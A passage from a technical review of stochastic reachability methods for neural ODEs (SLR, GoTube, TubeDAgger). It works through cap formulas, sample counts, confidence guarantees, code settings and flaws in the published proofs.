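Gruenbacher and colleagues' conclusion that SLR avoids the wrapping effect holds for the radius, but wrapping can still enter through λ because the interval solver has to carry a box of states from time zero to tⱼ. As the interval matrix widens, λ grows and the caps shrink. The same error that makes the tube too wide in LRT-NG therefore makes the search too long in SLR.

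### From caps to a confidence level

A cap of radius r around a random point contains x* exactly when the random point lies within r of x*. For a uniform sample, the probability of this is the cap's share of the whole surface. Cook (2023), in *Area and volume of hypersphere cap*, gives an exact formula for the area, from which the share is

p = ½ · I(sin²θ; (n − 1)/2, ½).

Here θ is the angle at the centre of the ball between the middle of the cap and its edge, so r = 2δ₀ sin(θ/2), and I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most numerical libraries include. The formula reduces to θ/π in two dimensions and (1 − cos θ)/2 in three.

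If the caps around N random points have shares p₁, …, p_N, SLR takes the probability that at least one contains x* to be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_N),

although this multiplication assumes that a cap's size does not depend on where its sample fell, which is false when the caps differ in size.

Gruenbacher and colleagues also prove that the probability that μm̄ ≥ m* tends to 1 as the number of samples grows. They interpret this as convergence to the smallest ellipsoid that contains the reachable set. However, the radius tends to μm*, so with μ = 1.1 the final ellipsoid is 10 percent too large in every direction and, in 16 dimensions, has 4.6 times the necessary volume.

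### How many samples the search needs

A limit on the number of samples follows from the smallest cap that can occur. No visited point has a distance above m̄, so the gap μm̄ − d(x) is at least (μ − 1)m̄. The sample maximum is in turn at least d(x₁), the distance at the first sampled point. With λ now a bound for the whole initial ball, every cap therefore has a radius of at least

r_bound = (μ − 1)d(x₁)/λ.

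To get a simple formula for the share of such a cap, Gruenbacher and colleagues replace the curved cap with the flat disc that spans its edge, which has a smaller area. The radius of the disc is ρ = r_bound · √(1 − r_bound²/4δ₀²), and the share is at least

p = [1/(2√π)] · [Γ(n/2)/Γ((n + 1)/2)] · (ρ/δ₀)ⁿ⁻¹,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. After N samples, the probability that every cap has missed x* is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to γ gives the limit in their third theorem:

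N_max = ln γ / ln(1 − p).

Since N_max is finite, they conclude that the problem of enclosing the reachable set in an ellipsoid with a stochastic guarantee is decidable. The theorem allows μ = 1, but then r_bound is zero and N_max is infinite, so μ must be greater than 1.

The simplest case to work out is uniform expansion, in which the flow multiplies all distances by the same factor. Every distance d(x) is then equal to λδ₀, and with μ = 1.1 every cap has a radius of exactly 0.1δ₀. The following numbers are calculations from the formula with γ = 0.01, not results of experiments:

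| State variables n | Share of the surface per cap | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 143 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 1,845 |
| 8 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁸ |
| 16 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ |

At a million trajectories per second, the search in 16 dimensions would take almost 1,500 years for a single time point. Using the exact area formula instead of the flat disc lowers this number by less than half a percent. The paper also states a simplified growth rate with exponent 2n instead of n − 1. That rate is a valid upper limit but far too high. For 16 dimensions and caps of radius 0.1δ₀, it gives a factor of 10³², compared with 10¹⁵ from the formula above.

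Uniform expansion covers every linear model, because SLR measures distances in the fitted metric of LRT-NG, where a linear model has a stretching factor of 1 and every distance equals δ₀. Uniform expansion is also the most favourable case for N_max, because d(x₁) cannot exceed λδ₀ and so r_bound cannot exceed (μ − 1)δ₀.

Raising the confidence by lowering γ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number of samples by only 1.5 in any dimension. Tightening the bound requires a much larger increase. In 16 dimensions, lowering μ from 1.2 to 1.1 multiplies the number by about 31,000, and even μ = 1.2 requires 1.5 × 10¹² samples. Gruenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a large μ and reducing it only if the resulting ball touches an unsafe region.

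A loose λ can increase the number of samples as much as a small μ. If the radius of the certain tube, λδ₀, is no more than μm*, SLR cannot improve on it. If it is k times m*, the caps at the maximiser have a radius of about (μ − 1)δ₀/k, and covering the maximiser takes about kⁿ⁻¹ times as many samples. With k = 10, the 1,845 samples in three dimensions become about 184,000, and in 16 dimensions the factor is 10¹⁵. SLR therefore needs the most samples when it could improve most on the certain tube. Computing λ separately for each cap reduces the problem but adds many interval integrations.

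### What happened when the team implemented it

Gruenbacher and colleagues wrote in their introduction that SLR scales up to large, real-life neural ODEs, but they published it without an implementation or experiments. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) calls it "a theoretical inquiry". *Robustness analysis of continuous-depth neural networks* (Neubauer, 2023), the dissertation of SLR's first author, describes it as a "purely theoretical framework" and lists only LRT-NG and GoTube as available tools.

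Gruenbacher and colleagues, largely the same team, later implemented SLR to compare it with GoTube. They report that they first had to fix inefficient sampling and vanishing gradients. Even then, the algorithm "blew up in time" on the Dubins car, a textbook vehicle model whose state is a position in the plane and a heading. They could not use it on their high-dimensional benchmarks.

A loose λ is a more likely cause of the failure than dimension. The car has only three state variables, and uniform expansion needs fewer than 2,000 samples in three dimensions, so dimension alone cannot explain the failure. On the same car, the tubes of LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD all explode after about 20 seconds because interval errors accumulate, and SLR depends on the same kind of interval bounds. The team first blames interval arithmetic, which they say fundamentally limits how far such methods scale. They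 also found that gradient climbs take more computation than a simple local search, and that propagating many starting states adds heavy overhead.

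## Running GoTube with estimated Lipschitz constants

Like SLR, GoTube covers the surface of the initial ball with caps, but it drops the two parts that made SLR slow. It draws more starting states instead of climbing from a sampled state to a nearby local maximum. SLR also uses interval arithmetic to compute a guaranteed bound on the stretching factor, which the GoTube papers call the local Lipschitz constant. GoTube instead estimates from its samples how much this factor varies. Gruenbacher and colleagues presented GoTube at the AAAI conference in 2022 and released a program written in JAX, a Python library that can run one calculation on thousands of inputs at once, often on a graphics processor.

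### More samples instead of a climb

Each gradient step in SLR leads to a new starting state, and the solver has to compute its trajectory from time zero. At the hundredth time point, each gradient step requires a hundred time steps of integration. GoTube keeps the same starting states throughout, so it can store each trajectory's current state and sensitivity matrix and advance both by one time step. Over 100 time points, this takes 100 time steps of integration per trajectory, compared with 5,050 if the solver restarted from time zero at each point. As in SLR, overestimates do not carry forward.

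Random sampling works well when many starting states end up almost as far out as the farthest one. In the linear model dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = 0, with the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), about 30 percent of the circle leads to a final distance of at least m*/1.1 at time 1. A tightness factor of 1.1 makes the tube wide enough if at least one sample falls in that part of the circle, and the probability that at least one of 14 random samples does is above 99 percent. In a real run m* is unknown, so there is no direct way to tell whether one has, but the caps provide an indirect way.

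### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies the initial ball, the time points, the tightness factor μ, the error probability γ, a batch size b and a way of measuring distance. GoTube creates an empty list V of visited starting states and draws a first batch of b states uniformly from the surface. At each time point tⱼ it sets the achieved probability p̄ to zero and then repeats the following steps while p̄ is below 1 − γ:

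1. Add the current batch to V.
2. Integrate the centre x₀ to time tⱼ.
3. Integrate the states in V to time tⱼ and take the largest distance from the central trajectory as the sample maximum m̄.
4. Compute the stretching factor λ at every state in V from the variational equation.
5. Estimate Δλ, a limit on how fast the stretching factor changes between starting states.
6. Compute the radius of the cap around every state in V, and mark the area that the caps cover.
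7. Compute p̄, the probability that μm̄ is at least the true maximum m*.
8. Draw another batch.

When the loop ends, GoTube sets the radius to δⱼ = μm̄, centres the ball on the central trajectory and moves to the next time point. After the last time point, it returns the sequence of balls.

The pseudocode contains two slips that matter for implementation. Step 8 draws the new batch from the whole ball, but the accompanying text and the area calculation both require samples from the surface. The loop also adds a new batch at every time point, even if the existing samples would be enough. The text describes new batches as only a possibility and reports roughly equal computing time per time point, which suggests that the program tries the existing samples first. A batch added later takes more computation because its trajectories must be computed from time zero up to the current time point.

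### The cap formula

Take a sampled starting state x with stretching factor λ, and another state y at distance r from it. If the stretching factor changes by at most Δλ per unit of distance, it is no more than λ + Δλr anywhere between x and y. The final distances d(x) and d(y) then differ by at most (λ + Δλr)r. The cap can extend until this difference would lift the distance to μm̄, so its radius satisfies

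λr + Δλr² = μm̄ − d(x).

The positive solution is

r = [−λ + √(λ² + 4Δλ(μm̄ − d(x)))] / (2Δλ).

Suppose λ = 2.7, Δλ = 5, m̄ = 0.27 and μ = 1.1, and the trajectory from x ends at a distance of 0.15. Then μm̄ = 0.297, and the gap on the right-hand side is 0.147. The square root is √10.23 ≈ 3.198, which gives r ≈ 0.050. With Δλ = 0, the equation reduces to SLR's formula, and r is 0.054. The difference matters more in high dimensions. For an initial ball of radius 0.1 in 16 dimensions, the smaller cap has less than a third of the larger one's area. Around the farthest sample, where the gap is only 0.027, the correction only lowers the radius from 0.0100 to 0.0098.

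The formula gives a slightly smaller radius than necessary because it applies the largest stretching factor to the entire path from x to y. Adding up the stretching along the path instead gives λr + ½Δλr² and would allow a radius of 0.052. The formula also divides zero by zero when Δλ = 0, as in any linear model. The equivalent form r = 2g/(λ + √(λ² + 4Δλg)), where g is the gap, avoids this.

GoTube thus computes a cap's radius with one line of arithmetic instead of SLR's interval integrations, but the bound on the cap is no longer certain to hold. Gruenbacher and colleagues define a "Lipschitz cap" as one whose points stay within μm̄ with a stated probability.

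### When the search stops

The radius μm̄ can be too small only if the caps miss the maximiser x*, or if the cap that contains x* is too large because Δλ is too low. In the paper's appendix, Gruenbacher and colleagues require the caps to contain x* with probability at least √(1 − γ), and a cap that contains it to be valid with at least the same probability. The two bounds multiply to 1 − γ, so for a 99 percent tube each bound is about 0.995.

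The first of them comes from SLR's product formula for the caps' shares of the surface and its assumption that a cap's size does not depend on where its sample fell. The pseudocode does this calculation in a function named computeProb, which takes γ, the cap radii, the number of state variables and δ₀. Since the function does not receive the caps' positions, it cannot measure the area they cover together, although the pseudocode marks that area one line earlier. By the appendix's argument, p̄ should be the product formula's result multiplied by √(1 − γ).

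In the linear example Δλ is zero, and with μ = 1.1 and γ = 0.01 the formula reaches 0.995 after about 40 samples. That is nearly three times the 14 that are enough, because m* is unknown.

### Estimating Δλ from random pairs

The estimate starts from pairs of random starting states. For a pair a and b, the difference quotient

|λ_a − λ_b| / ‖a − b‖

measures how fast the stretching factor changes between them. The procedure draws m pairs, keeps the largest of their quotients and calls it X. It repeats this n times with fresh pairs to obtain n independent values of X.

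The model dx₁/dt = x₁², dx₂/dt = 0 illustrates these numbers. At time 1, the stretching factor is 1/(1 − x₁)² where x₁ is positive and 1 elsewhere. On the circle of radius 0.1 around the origin, the starting states at 0 and 90 degrees give a quotient of 1.66, those at 60 and 80 degrees give 2.08, and those at 120 and 200 degrees give 0. With m = 3, these pairs produce one value, X = 2.08. No pair on the circle gives more than about 2.09. A larger m usually brings X closer to that limit but uses more starting states for each value. The lemma behind the procedure does not specify m or n.

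The next step is to find a number that X rarely exceeds. Let F(x) be the unknown probability that X is at most x, and F̂(x) the fraction of the n observed values that are at most x. Gruenbacher and colleagues fit a generalized extreme value distribution G, which has parameters for location, scale and shape, to the observed values. A classical theorem justifies this choice. If the suitably rescaled maximum of independent draws converges to a distribution as the number of draws grows, the limit is a generalized extreme value distribution.

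They then lower the fitted curve twice:

F_L(x) = G(x) − D − ε, with ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

D is the misfit, the largest amount by which G exceeds F̂ at any point. The margin ε comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With n independent observations, the probability that the observed fractions exceed the true probabilities by more than ε anywhere is at most α. F_L therefore lies below F everywhere with probability at least 1 − α. Δλ is the point at which F_L reaches a chosen level, so when F_L lies below F, the true probability that X is at most Δλ is at least that level.

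To make a cap valid with probability √(1 − γ), the appendix splits this probability again into two equal factors of (1 − γ)^(1/4). One is the probability that F_L lies below F, and the other is the level at which to read off Δλ. For a 99 percent tube, each factor is about 0.9975.

The fitted curve is unnecessary. By the definition of D, the curve G − D never rises above F̂, so the simpler bound F̂ − ε is also valid and is at least as high as F_L everywhere. It therefore never gives a larger Δλ than F_L does. Finding Δλ with the simpler bound only requires sorting the observed values and picking one near the top. With a million values and γ = 0.01, ε is 0.0017 and Δλ is roughly the 780th largest value. In the same case, a misfit above 0.0008 would prevent the fitted version from giving any Δλ.

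No answer exists because F_L never rises above 1 − D − ε. If this ceiling is below the required level, there is no point at which to read off Δλ. Even with a perfect fit, n therefore has to exceed a minimum that follows from the formula for ε:

| Confidence of the tube | Level at which to read Δλ | Smallest number n of observed maxima |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9740 | 2,700 |
| 95% | 0.9873 | 13,400 |
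| 99% | 0.9975 | 475,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.99975 | 66 million |

In SLR, raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies the number of samples by 1.5. Here it multiplies the number of maxima by about 140, and each maximum needs its own 2m starting states.

For the Dubins car, Gruenbacher and colleagues report a 99 percent tube from 20,000 samples, with μ = 1.1 and a runtime of one hour. Those samples form at most 10,000 pairs that share no states, far fewer than 475,000. Unless the program drew its pairs from a separate, much larger sample, it must have either reused states across pairs, which breaks the independence that the margin ε requires, or computed Δλ another way.

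In the December 2021 version, the pseudocode still specified an "expected local difference quotient" and the text referred to mean statistics, although the theorem already used the quantile. The conference version corrected both. An implementation based on the older wording would use an average, which many pairs exceed, so its caps would be too large.

### Defining a model and starting a run

In the README of the released code, Gruenbacher and colleagues explain that a user describes each model in a small Python class. The class needs a centre `cx`, a radius `rad`, the number of state variables `dim` and a function `fdyn` that returns the time derivative of the state. The user also adds a line to the function `get_model` so that the program can find the class by name. Their example, a pole on a cart with a linear controller, has four state variables: the pole's angular velocity, the cart's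 velocity, the pole's angle and the cart's position. The centre is (0, 0, 0.001, 0) and the radius is 0.0001. `fdyn` must return the derivatives in the same order as the variables. If the user swaps two of them, the program may still run but will compute a tube for a different system.

The user then runs `main.py` with these settings:

- `--time_horizon` is the length of the tube in seconds.
- `--time_step` is the interval between the times at which the tube has a ball. With a horizon of 2 and a step of 0.1, the program computes 20 balls after the initial one. The solver chooses its own, usually smaller, internal steps.
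- `--batch_size` is the number of starting states in each new batch. The README examples use 100 for the van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, and 10,000 for the cart-pole with a CT-RNN controller.
- `--gamma` is the error probability, so a 95 percent tube needs 0.05. The paper's pseudocode calls γ the "confidence level", but a user who enters 0.95 is asking for only 5 percent confidence.
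- `--mu` is the tightness factor. At 1.5, the tube's radius is one and a half times the distance of the farthest sample.

The file *stochastic_reachtube.py* computes the trajectories. It joins each state and its sensitivity matrix into one long vector and passes a batch of these vectors to JAX's ODE solver, `odeint`. The user does not have to supply the matrix ∂f/∂x, because JAX derives it from `fdyn` by automatic differentiation. One function advances stored samples by a single time step, and another integrates new samples from time zero. The central trajectory runs on the CPU, which a comment in the code describes as faster for this task. This file does not calculate Δλ or p̄.

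The class in this file defaults to μ = 1.5, γ = 0.01 and a batch size of 1. Its `samples` setting changes only the number of trajectories in the plot, not the guarantee. Both of the solver's error tolerances are 10⁻¹⁰, but they control an error estimate and are not proven bounds like those of a validated solver. JAX uses single precision by default, which gives about seven significant digits, so a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ makes sense only in double precision. Users who call the class from their own script should check that double precision is enabled.

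The program requires models whose equation does not depend on time. *dynamics.py* checks this by evaluating `fdyn` at times 0 and 1, with every state coordinate set to 1, and raises an error if the results differ. A model with the forcing term sin(2πt) passes the test because this term is zero at both times. The program would then compute a wrong tube without warning, because it resets time to zero at every time step. Making time an extra state variable avoids this problem. The initial ball then also contains slightly earlier and later starting times, so the tube covers somewhat more than necessary, and the search has one more dimension.

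### When a run is slow or the tube is too wide

If a run is slow, raising μ is the first change to try. The gap at the farthest sample is (μ − 1)m̄, so raising μ from 1.1 to 1.5 makes it five times as large. With λ = 2.7, Δλ = 5 and m̄ = 0.27 as before, the radius of that cap grows from 0.0098 to 0.046. In four dimensions, with δ₀ = 0.1, the cap's area becomes about 100 times as large, so the search needs far fewer samples. However, the ball's volume also grows, by a factor of about 3.5. For 16 variables that factor is 143, but the number of samples falls even more steeply.

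A larger batch also saves time, if it fits in memory, because the algorithm recomputes Δλ and all the caps after each batch. With 16 state variables, each starting state requires 272 numbers, so 10,000 starting states take up about 22 megabytes in double precision, not counting the solver's working copies. A very large batch may use more samples than needed, since the algorithm checks p̄ only between batches.

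The other two settings, the time step and γ, change what the result means. A longer time step leaves fewer balls to compute but widens the gaps between the times the tube covers. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the minimum number of maxima from 475,000 to 13,400 but weakens the guarantee.

If the tube is too wide, drawing more samples will not narrow it, because extra samples can only raise m̄ and with it the radius. Lowering μ does narrow the tube, but at μ = 1.1 the radius is already at most 10 percent larger than that of the smallest ball around the central trajectory that encloses the reachable set, since m̄ never exceeds m*. If that ball touches an unsafe region, no μ above 1 will keep the tube clear of the region unless the samples have missed the farthest trajectories and the tube is too small.

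In that case the shape of the enclosure has to change. The metric function in *dynamics.py* has an option that replaces balls with the fitted ellipsoids of LRT-NG. These help less when the sensitivity matrix varies a lot across the initial ball. The user can then cover the initial ball with several smaller ones and compute a tube for each, but the error probabilities add up. With ten runs, each needs γ = 0.001 to keep the total at 0.01.

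## What a 99 percent tube promises and how to use it

In the GoTube paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues prove a statement about a single time point. With enough samples,

Pr(μm̄ ≥ m*) ≥ 1 − γ.

Only the sample maximum m̄ varies between runs. If the proof is right and γ is 0.01, at least 99 percent of runs give a ball that contains the whole reachable set at that time.

### A success rate over repeated runs

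In the earlier linear model dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = 0, with the initial ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), m* is 0.272 at time 1. If each run draws exactly 14 starting states and uses μ = 1.1, about 7 in 1,000 runs give a ball too small to contain every trajectory. In a typical failed run, the farthest sample ends at a distance of 0.241, so the ball has a radius of 0.265. About 15 percent of the trajectories that start on the surface of the initial ball then end outside the computed ball, compared with only about 0.5 percent of those that start anywhere in the initial ball.

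The 99 percent is the chance that a run succeeds, meaning that its tube contains every trajectory. It is not the share of trajectories that stay inside, which is 100 percent in a successful run and can be almost anything in a failed one. A statement about 99 percent of trajectories is a mass guarantee, which requires a different calculation. The figure is also not the chance that a given trajectory stays inside, since the central trajectory is inside in every run, while the farthest one is inside only if the run succeeds.

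A failed run looks like a successful one. The program reports the same confidence, and every trajectory it used lies inside the ball, because the radius is μ times the largest distance among them. New trajectories are a better test. The plotting function in *stochastic_reachtube.py* draws 100 new starting states by default, and in the failed run above, some of their trajectories would almost certainly end outside the ball. But if only one starting state in a million leads outside, a 95 percent chance of finding one requires about three million new trajectories.

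Choosing among finished tubes also changes the failure rate. Suppose a user makes ten independent runs, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, and keeps the smallest ball. That ball is too small if any of the ten is, which happens 9.6 percent of the time. Keeping the largest ball lowers the failure rate, because it is too small only if all ten are.

### What a certain tube offers instead

A deterministic overapproximation contains the reachable set on every run, and the user can usually see when the method fails. For example, when Gruenbacher and colleagues tried to compute 10-second tubes for a cart-pole with a CT-RNN controller, LRT, LRT-NG, CAPD and Flow* all ended with infinite or undefined values.

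Excess width also remains a practical problem. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou describe existing tools with formal guarantees as often too conservative or too slow for modern learning and online planning, and they propose a faster formal method. GoTube instead accepts what its developers call a "weaker notion of conservativeness".

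A tube that is certain to contain every trajectory can raise a false alarm, but it cannot miss a dangerous trajectory unless the software has errors. A sampled tube with μ = 1.1 has little excess radius, so it is less prone to false alarms, but it can miss a dangerous trajectory. Users can combine the two by relying on the certain tube while it stays narrow and then switching to the sampled one. For the cart-pole with the CT-RNN controller, that means using LRT-NG for the first second and GoTube for the remaining nine.

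### One time point or the whole tube

A tube is correct only if all its balls are. By the union bound, the chance that at least one ball is too small is at most the sum of the individual balls' chances. With 50 time points and γ = 0.01 at each, that sum is 0.5, so the guarantee for the whole tube is only 50 percent. A 99 percent guarantee over 500 time points requires an error probability of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, at each point.

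GoTube applies γ separately at each time point, but its documentation presents the result as the confidence of the whole tube. In the README, Gruenbacher and colleagues give a command for a "95% confidence reachtube" that lasts one second and has a ball every 0.02 seconds. Each of the 50 balls has an error probability of 0.05, so the union bound on the error probability of the whole tube is 2.5. A bound of 1 or more gives no guarantee. The default settings in *stochastic_reachtube.py*, a 10-second horizon with 0.1-second steps and γ = 0.01, give a bound of exactly 1, which also guarantees nothing.

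The real joint confidence may be much higher, because GoTube uses the same starting states at every time point. In the linear model, the trajectories that end farthest out always start near 0 or 180 degrees. If a set of samples is good enough at the last time point, it is also good enough at all earlier ones, so the whole tube fails no more often than its last ball.

In other models, the farthest trajectories at different times start from different parts of the surface. Suppose that at each of 50 time points a different 2 percent of the surface produces trajectories that are far enough out, and the run draws 228 starting states. The chance of drawing no state from the relevant part at any one time is 1 percent, as before, but the chance of drawing at least one from each of the 50 parts is only 60 percent. A user who does not know which case applies has to rely on the union bound.

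In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues state that SLR covers each reachable set with probability above 1 − γ. This does not guarantee the same probability for the whole tube, although they write that it "holds also for the whole Reachtube" because a tube is a series of such sets. SLR draws new samples at each time point. If these draws are independent and each ball fails 1 percent of the time, all 50 balls in a tube are correct in 0.99⁵⁰, or 60 percent, of runs. With 500 balls, the figure is 0.7 percent.

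Correcting this in SLR takes little extra computation because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ. Lowering γ from 0.01 to 0.00002 requires about 2.3 times as many samples per time point. In GoTube, the same change greatly increases the computation needed to estimate Δλ. The formula that gives a minimum of 475,000 maxima for a 99 percent tube gives a minimum of about 240 billion maxima for γ = 0.00002.

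Repeating a run at lower confidence avoids most of this computation. If a user runs GoTube five times with γ = 0.1 and keeps the largest of the five radii at each time point, that radius is too small only if all five runs failed there, which has a probability of at most 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Over 500 time points, the probability of any such failure is at most 0.005, so the joint confidence is at least 99.5 percent. Each run needs 2,700 maxima per time point, or 13,500 for all five. The combined tube is no looser than the original method allows, since no radius can exceed μm*.

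The runs must be independent, so the program's `fixed_seed` option, which is meant for comparing algorithms, has to stay off. Repetition also works only if the stated error probability is correct. If each run actually fails half the time, all five fail about 3 percent of the time, and there is no longer a guarantee over 500 time points.

### Between the time points

The balls cover only the listed times, but a user with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant C for the model can extend them to the times in between. If the listed times are h apart, then by Grönwall's inequality the distance between two trajectories changes by at most a factor of e^(Ch/2) within half a step, forwards or backwards. The user can therefore multiply each radius by this factor and move the ball along the central trajectory for half a step in each direction. If the original ball contained every trajectory at its listed time,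 the enlarged ball contains them throughout that interval, so the extension adds no further chance of error.

With C = 10, the radius grows by about 11 percent for a step of 0.02 and by 65 percent for a step of 0.1, so short steps are worth using even though they add terms to the union bound. C must hold wherever the trajectories go, and for ellipsoids the user must measure it in the fitted metric.

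### Errors in the computed trajectories

The theorem applies to exact trajectories, but GoTube's solver gives no proven bound on its error, and later stretching can magnify the error made in any step. With a stretching factor of 22,000, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ near the start grows to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

If a proven number e bounded the error of every computed state, the tube could allow for it. The measured distance between two trajectories can be off by 2e, and the computed centre of the ball by e, so a safe radius is

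μ(m̄ + 2e) + e.

For μ = 1.1, this adds 3.2e to the usual radius. The cap calculation also needs an allowance because it uses the same computed distances and sensitivity matrices.

In practice, only a validated solver provides such an e. Without one, a user can repeat the run with a tolerance a hundred times looser and see how far the final states move. If they move much less than the tube's radius, solver error is unlikely to matter, although this check is not a proof.

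### Deciding whether a model is safe

Combining the advice of Gruenbacher and colleagues to start with a large μ with a check for counterexamples gives a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe. At each time point, it works as follows:

1. Compute the ball with a large tightness factor, such as μ = 1.5.
2. If any sampled trajectory is in the unsafe set, stop. The model is unsafe.
3. If the ball does not touch the unsafe set, go on to the next time point.
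4. If it does touch, lower μ, keep the existing samples and add new ones until the caps reach the required probability again. Then return to step 2.

The ball avoids the unsafe set if μ is below D/m̄, where D is the distance from the central trajectory to the nearest unsafe state. If D is less than m̄, no permitted μ is small enough.

The linear model illustrates the possible outcomes. At time 1 its central trajectory is at (2.718, 0), and we assume that the samples have found the true maximum distance from that point, 0.272. If the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 3.05, their distance D from the center is 0.332, so the ball reaches them at μ = 1.5 but not at μ = 1.2. If the unsafe states are instead those with x₁ ≥ 2.95, the farthest sample is a counterexample because it ends at x₁ = 2.990.

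If they are the states with x₂ ≥ 0.2, D is only 0.2, so the ball touches them for every μ. No trajectory reaches them, because x₂ never exceeds 0.1. The overlap comes from the ball's round shape. The fitted ellipse at μ = 1.2 reaches only x₂ = 0.12, so it does not touch them.

A counterexample does not depend on the confidence level. If its trajectory only just enters the unsafe set, solver error could be responsible. A validated solver can check this by starting from the trajectory's initial state. Its boxes begin with almost no width, so they usually stay narrow for much longer than boxes that must contain the whole initial ball.

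The confidence at a single time point is enough for the verdict "safe". Suppose the model is unsafe because some trajectory is in the unsafe set at the 37th time point. Whether or not the other balls are correct, the procedure can approve the model only if the 37th ball misses that trajectory, and the probability of this is at most γ. With γ = 0.01, the procedure therefore approves an unsafe model in at most 1 percent of runs, however many time points there are. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

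Trying several values of μ adds chances of error, because the 37th ball may be wrong at any of them. A user who allows up to five values should set γ to 0.002. The argument also requires the user to fix the unsafe set before the run. Someone who wants to compare the tube later with obstacles not yet known needs the joint confidence that all the balls are correct at once.

The 1 percent is the chance that an unsafe model passes, not the chance that a model that passed is unsafe. Suppose a developer trains and tests 1,000 controllers, of which 990 are unsafe. On average, up to about 10 unsafe controllers may pass, along with at most 10 safe ones, so half of the approved controllers could be unsafe. Retraining until a controller passes creates the same problem. Lowering γ reduces it, as does retesting every approved controller with new samples.

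### TubeDAgger: a tube that decides when the expert steps in

*TubeDAgger*, from October 2025, uses sampled tubes to decide when an expert controller should take over from a novice in interactive imitation learning. The novice learns to copy the expert while the two take turns operating the system. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a separate "doubt model" to predict when the novice's action will differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger adds two thresholds to keep control from flipping back and forth, and adds noise to the expert's actions to make the training data more varied.

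TubeDAgger keeps the thresholds and the noise but replaces the doubt model with a GoTube tube around the expert's trajectories, computed once before training. At each time, it divides the current state's distance from the tube's centre by the tube's radius. The expert takes over when this ratio exceeds an upper threshold, such as 0.8, and hands back control when the ratio falls below a lower one, such as 0.5. The novice then trains on the states in which the expert was in control and the expert's actions there. The algorithm must track the time elapsed in the current attempt, because that determines which ball to use.

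Its developers tested it on simulated robots and pendulums. The baselines were LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which uses the disagreement within a group of networks and had five times as many parameters. Each cell in the table gives the novice's median reward over five runs, followed by the mean number of switches between novice and expert before the novice could solve the task alone:

| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
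|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8,013 / 242 | 8,066 / 220 | 7,740 / 187 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,197 / 536 | 10,790 / 109 | 9,135 / 84 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8,651 / 2,327 | 8,666 / 0 | 9,360 / 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 / 1,426 | 1,000 / 284 | 1,000 / 32 |

TubeDAgger needed the fewest switches on three tasks and tied with EnsembleDAgger on the fourth. The paper describes the reward as unchanged, but compared with LazyDAgger it was 3 percent lower on the ant, 10 percent lower on the half-cheetah and 8 percent higher on the double pendulum. The exact number of switches is also uncertain, because a second table in the appendix, with almost the same caption, gives 10 switches for TubeDAgger on the ant and 171.5 for LazyDAgger. TubeDAgger still has the fewest on every task it solved, so the finding that it needs fewer switches is more reliable than the size of the reduction.

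The paper also presents the tube as a way to avoid tuning thresholds for each task. This works well on the double pendulum, where three of the four threshold pairs gave TubeDAgger median rewards between 9,082 and 9,084. LazyDAgger's rewards on the same task ranged from 268 to 8,953. But on the half-cheetah, the same three pairs gave TubeDAgger rewards from 4,365 to 7,338. The fourth pair, 0.9 and 1, did badly on every task.

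During training, TubeDAgger relies on the tube's centre, shape and approximate size, and hardly on its confidence level. If the radius is 10 percent too small, a threshold of 0.8 acts like one of 0.72 in a correct tube, and the expert steps in a little earlier. This is fortunate because the tubes used γ = 0.2, so the union bound gives no guarantee beyond four time points. The paper's text gives μ as 1.1, but its list of settings gives 1.0. If μ was 1.0, there is no margin above the farthest sample, and GoTube's theorem does not apply.

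The tube also does not show that the novice is safe while it is in control. It encloses the states that the expert reaches when steering, and the novice may steer somewhere else from the same state. Safety during training depends on whether the expert can recover once the state crosses the threshold. In a simple navigation task, the novice and expert together kept a constant reward throughout training, which suggests that the expert could recover in that task.

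In its appendix, *TubeDAgger* does make a claim that depends on the confidence level: if each ball of a tube computed for the trained novice lies inside the expert's ball for the same time, the novice is as safe as the expert with probability p. Here p is the probability that the novice's tube contains its trajectories at all times together. GoTube does not supply this joint probability, so the user would have to obtain it through the union bound or repeated runs. If the unsafe states are known in advance, it is simpler to check the novice's tube against them directly, which requires only the confidence at each time point.

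## Whether GoTube's computed confidence is justified

GoTube stops drawing samples when its formula gives a probability of at least 1 − γ that the tube is large enough. Nobody checks this probability by counting successes and failures, so the reported 99 percent depends entirely on the proof behind the formula. Gruenbacher and colleagues give that proof in the appendix to the December 2021 version of their paper. The proof must show that the caps are valid, which depends on the estimate of Δλ, and that at least one of them probably contains the maximiser x*.

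The estimate of Δλ is sound if there are enough independent pairs. The cap radii and the coverage probability are not justified, and because of either error alone, the true confidence can be close to zero when the reported confidence is 99 percent. Both errors occur in models simple enough that the true answer is known.

### From random pairs to one particular point

Lemma 1 and the first half of the proof of Theorem 1 show that, for two new random starting states a and b, the quotient |λ_a − λ_b|/‖a − b‖ is at most Δλ with probability at least 1 − γ. This part is correct, except that the definition of the observed fractions F̂ is missing a division by n.

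The cap radius requires a different fact. If the cap around a sample x contains x*, the final distances d(x) and d(x*) differ by at most λ_z‖x − x*‖, where z is some unknown point on the straight segment between them. The cap is therefore safe if

λ_z ≤ λ_x + Δλ‖x − x*‖.

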